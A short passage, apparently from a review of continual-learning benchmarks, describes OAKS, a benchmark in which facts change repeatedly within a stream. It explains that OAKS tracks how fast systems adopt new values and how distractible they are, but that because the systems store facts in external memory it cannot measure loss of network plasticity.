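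Neither of these tests focuses on facts that change more than once. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists a benchmark, OAKS, in which individual facts may change repeatedly within a stream. OAKS measures how long a system takes to adopt each new value and how easily irrelevant information distracts it. The systems store the facts in an external memory instead of the network's weights, so OAKS can show whether they keep track of the current value but not whether repeated changes reduce a network's plasticity.
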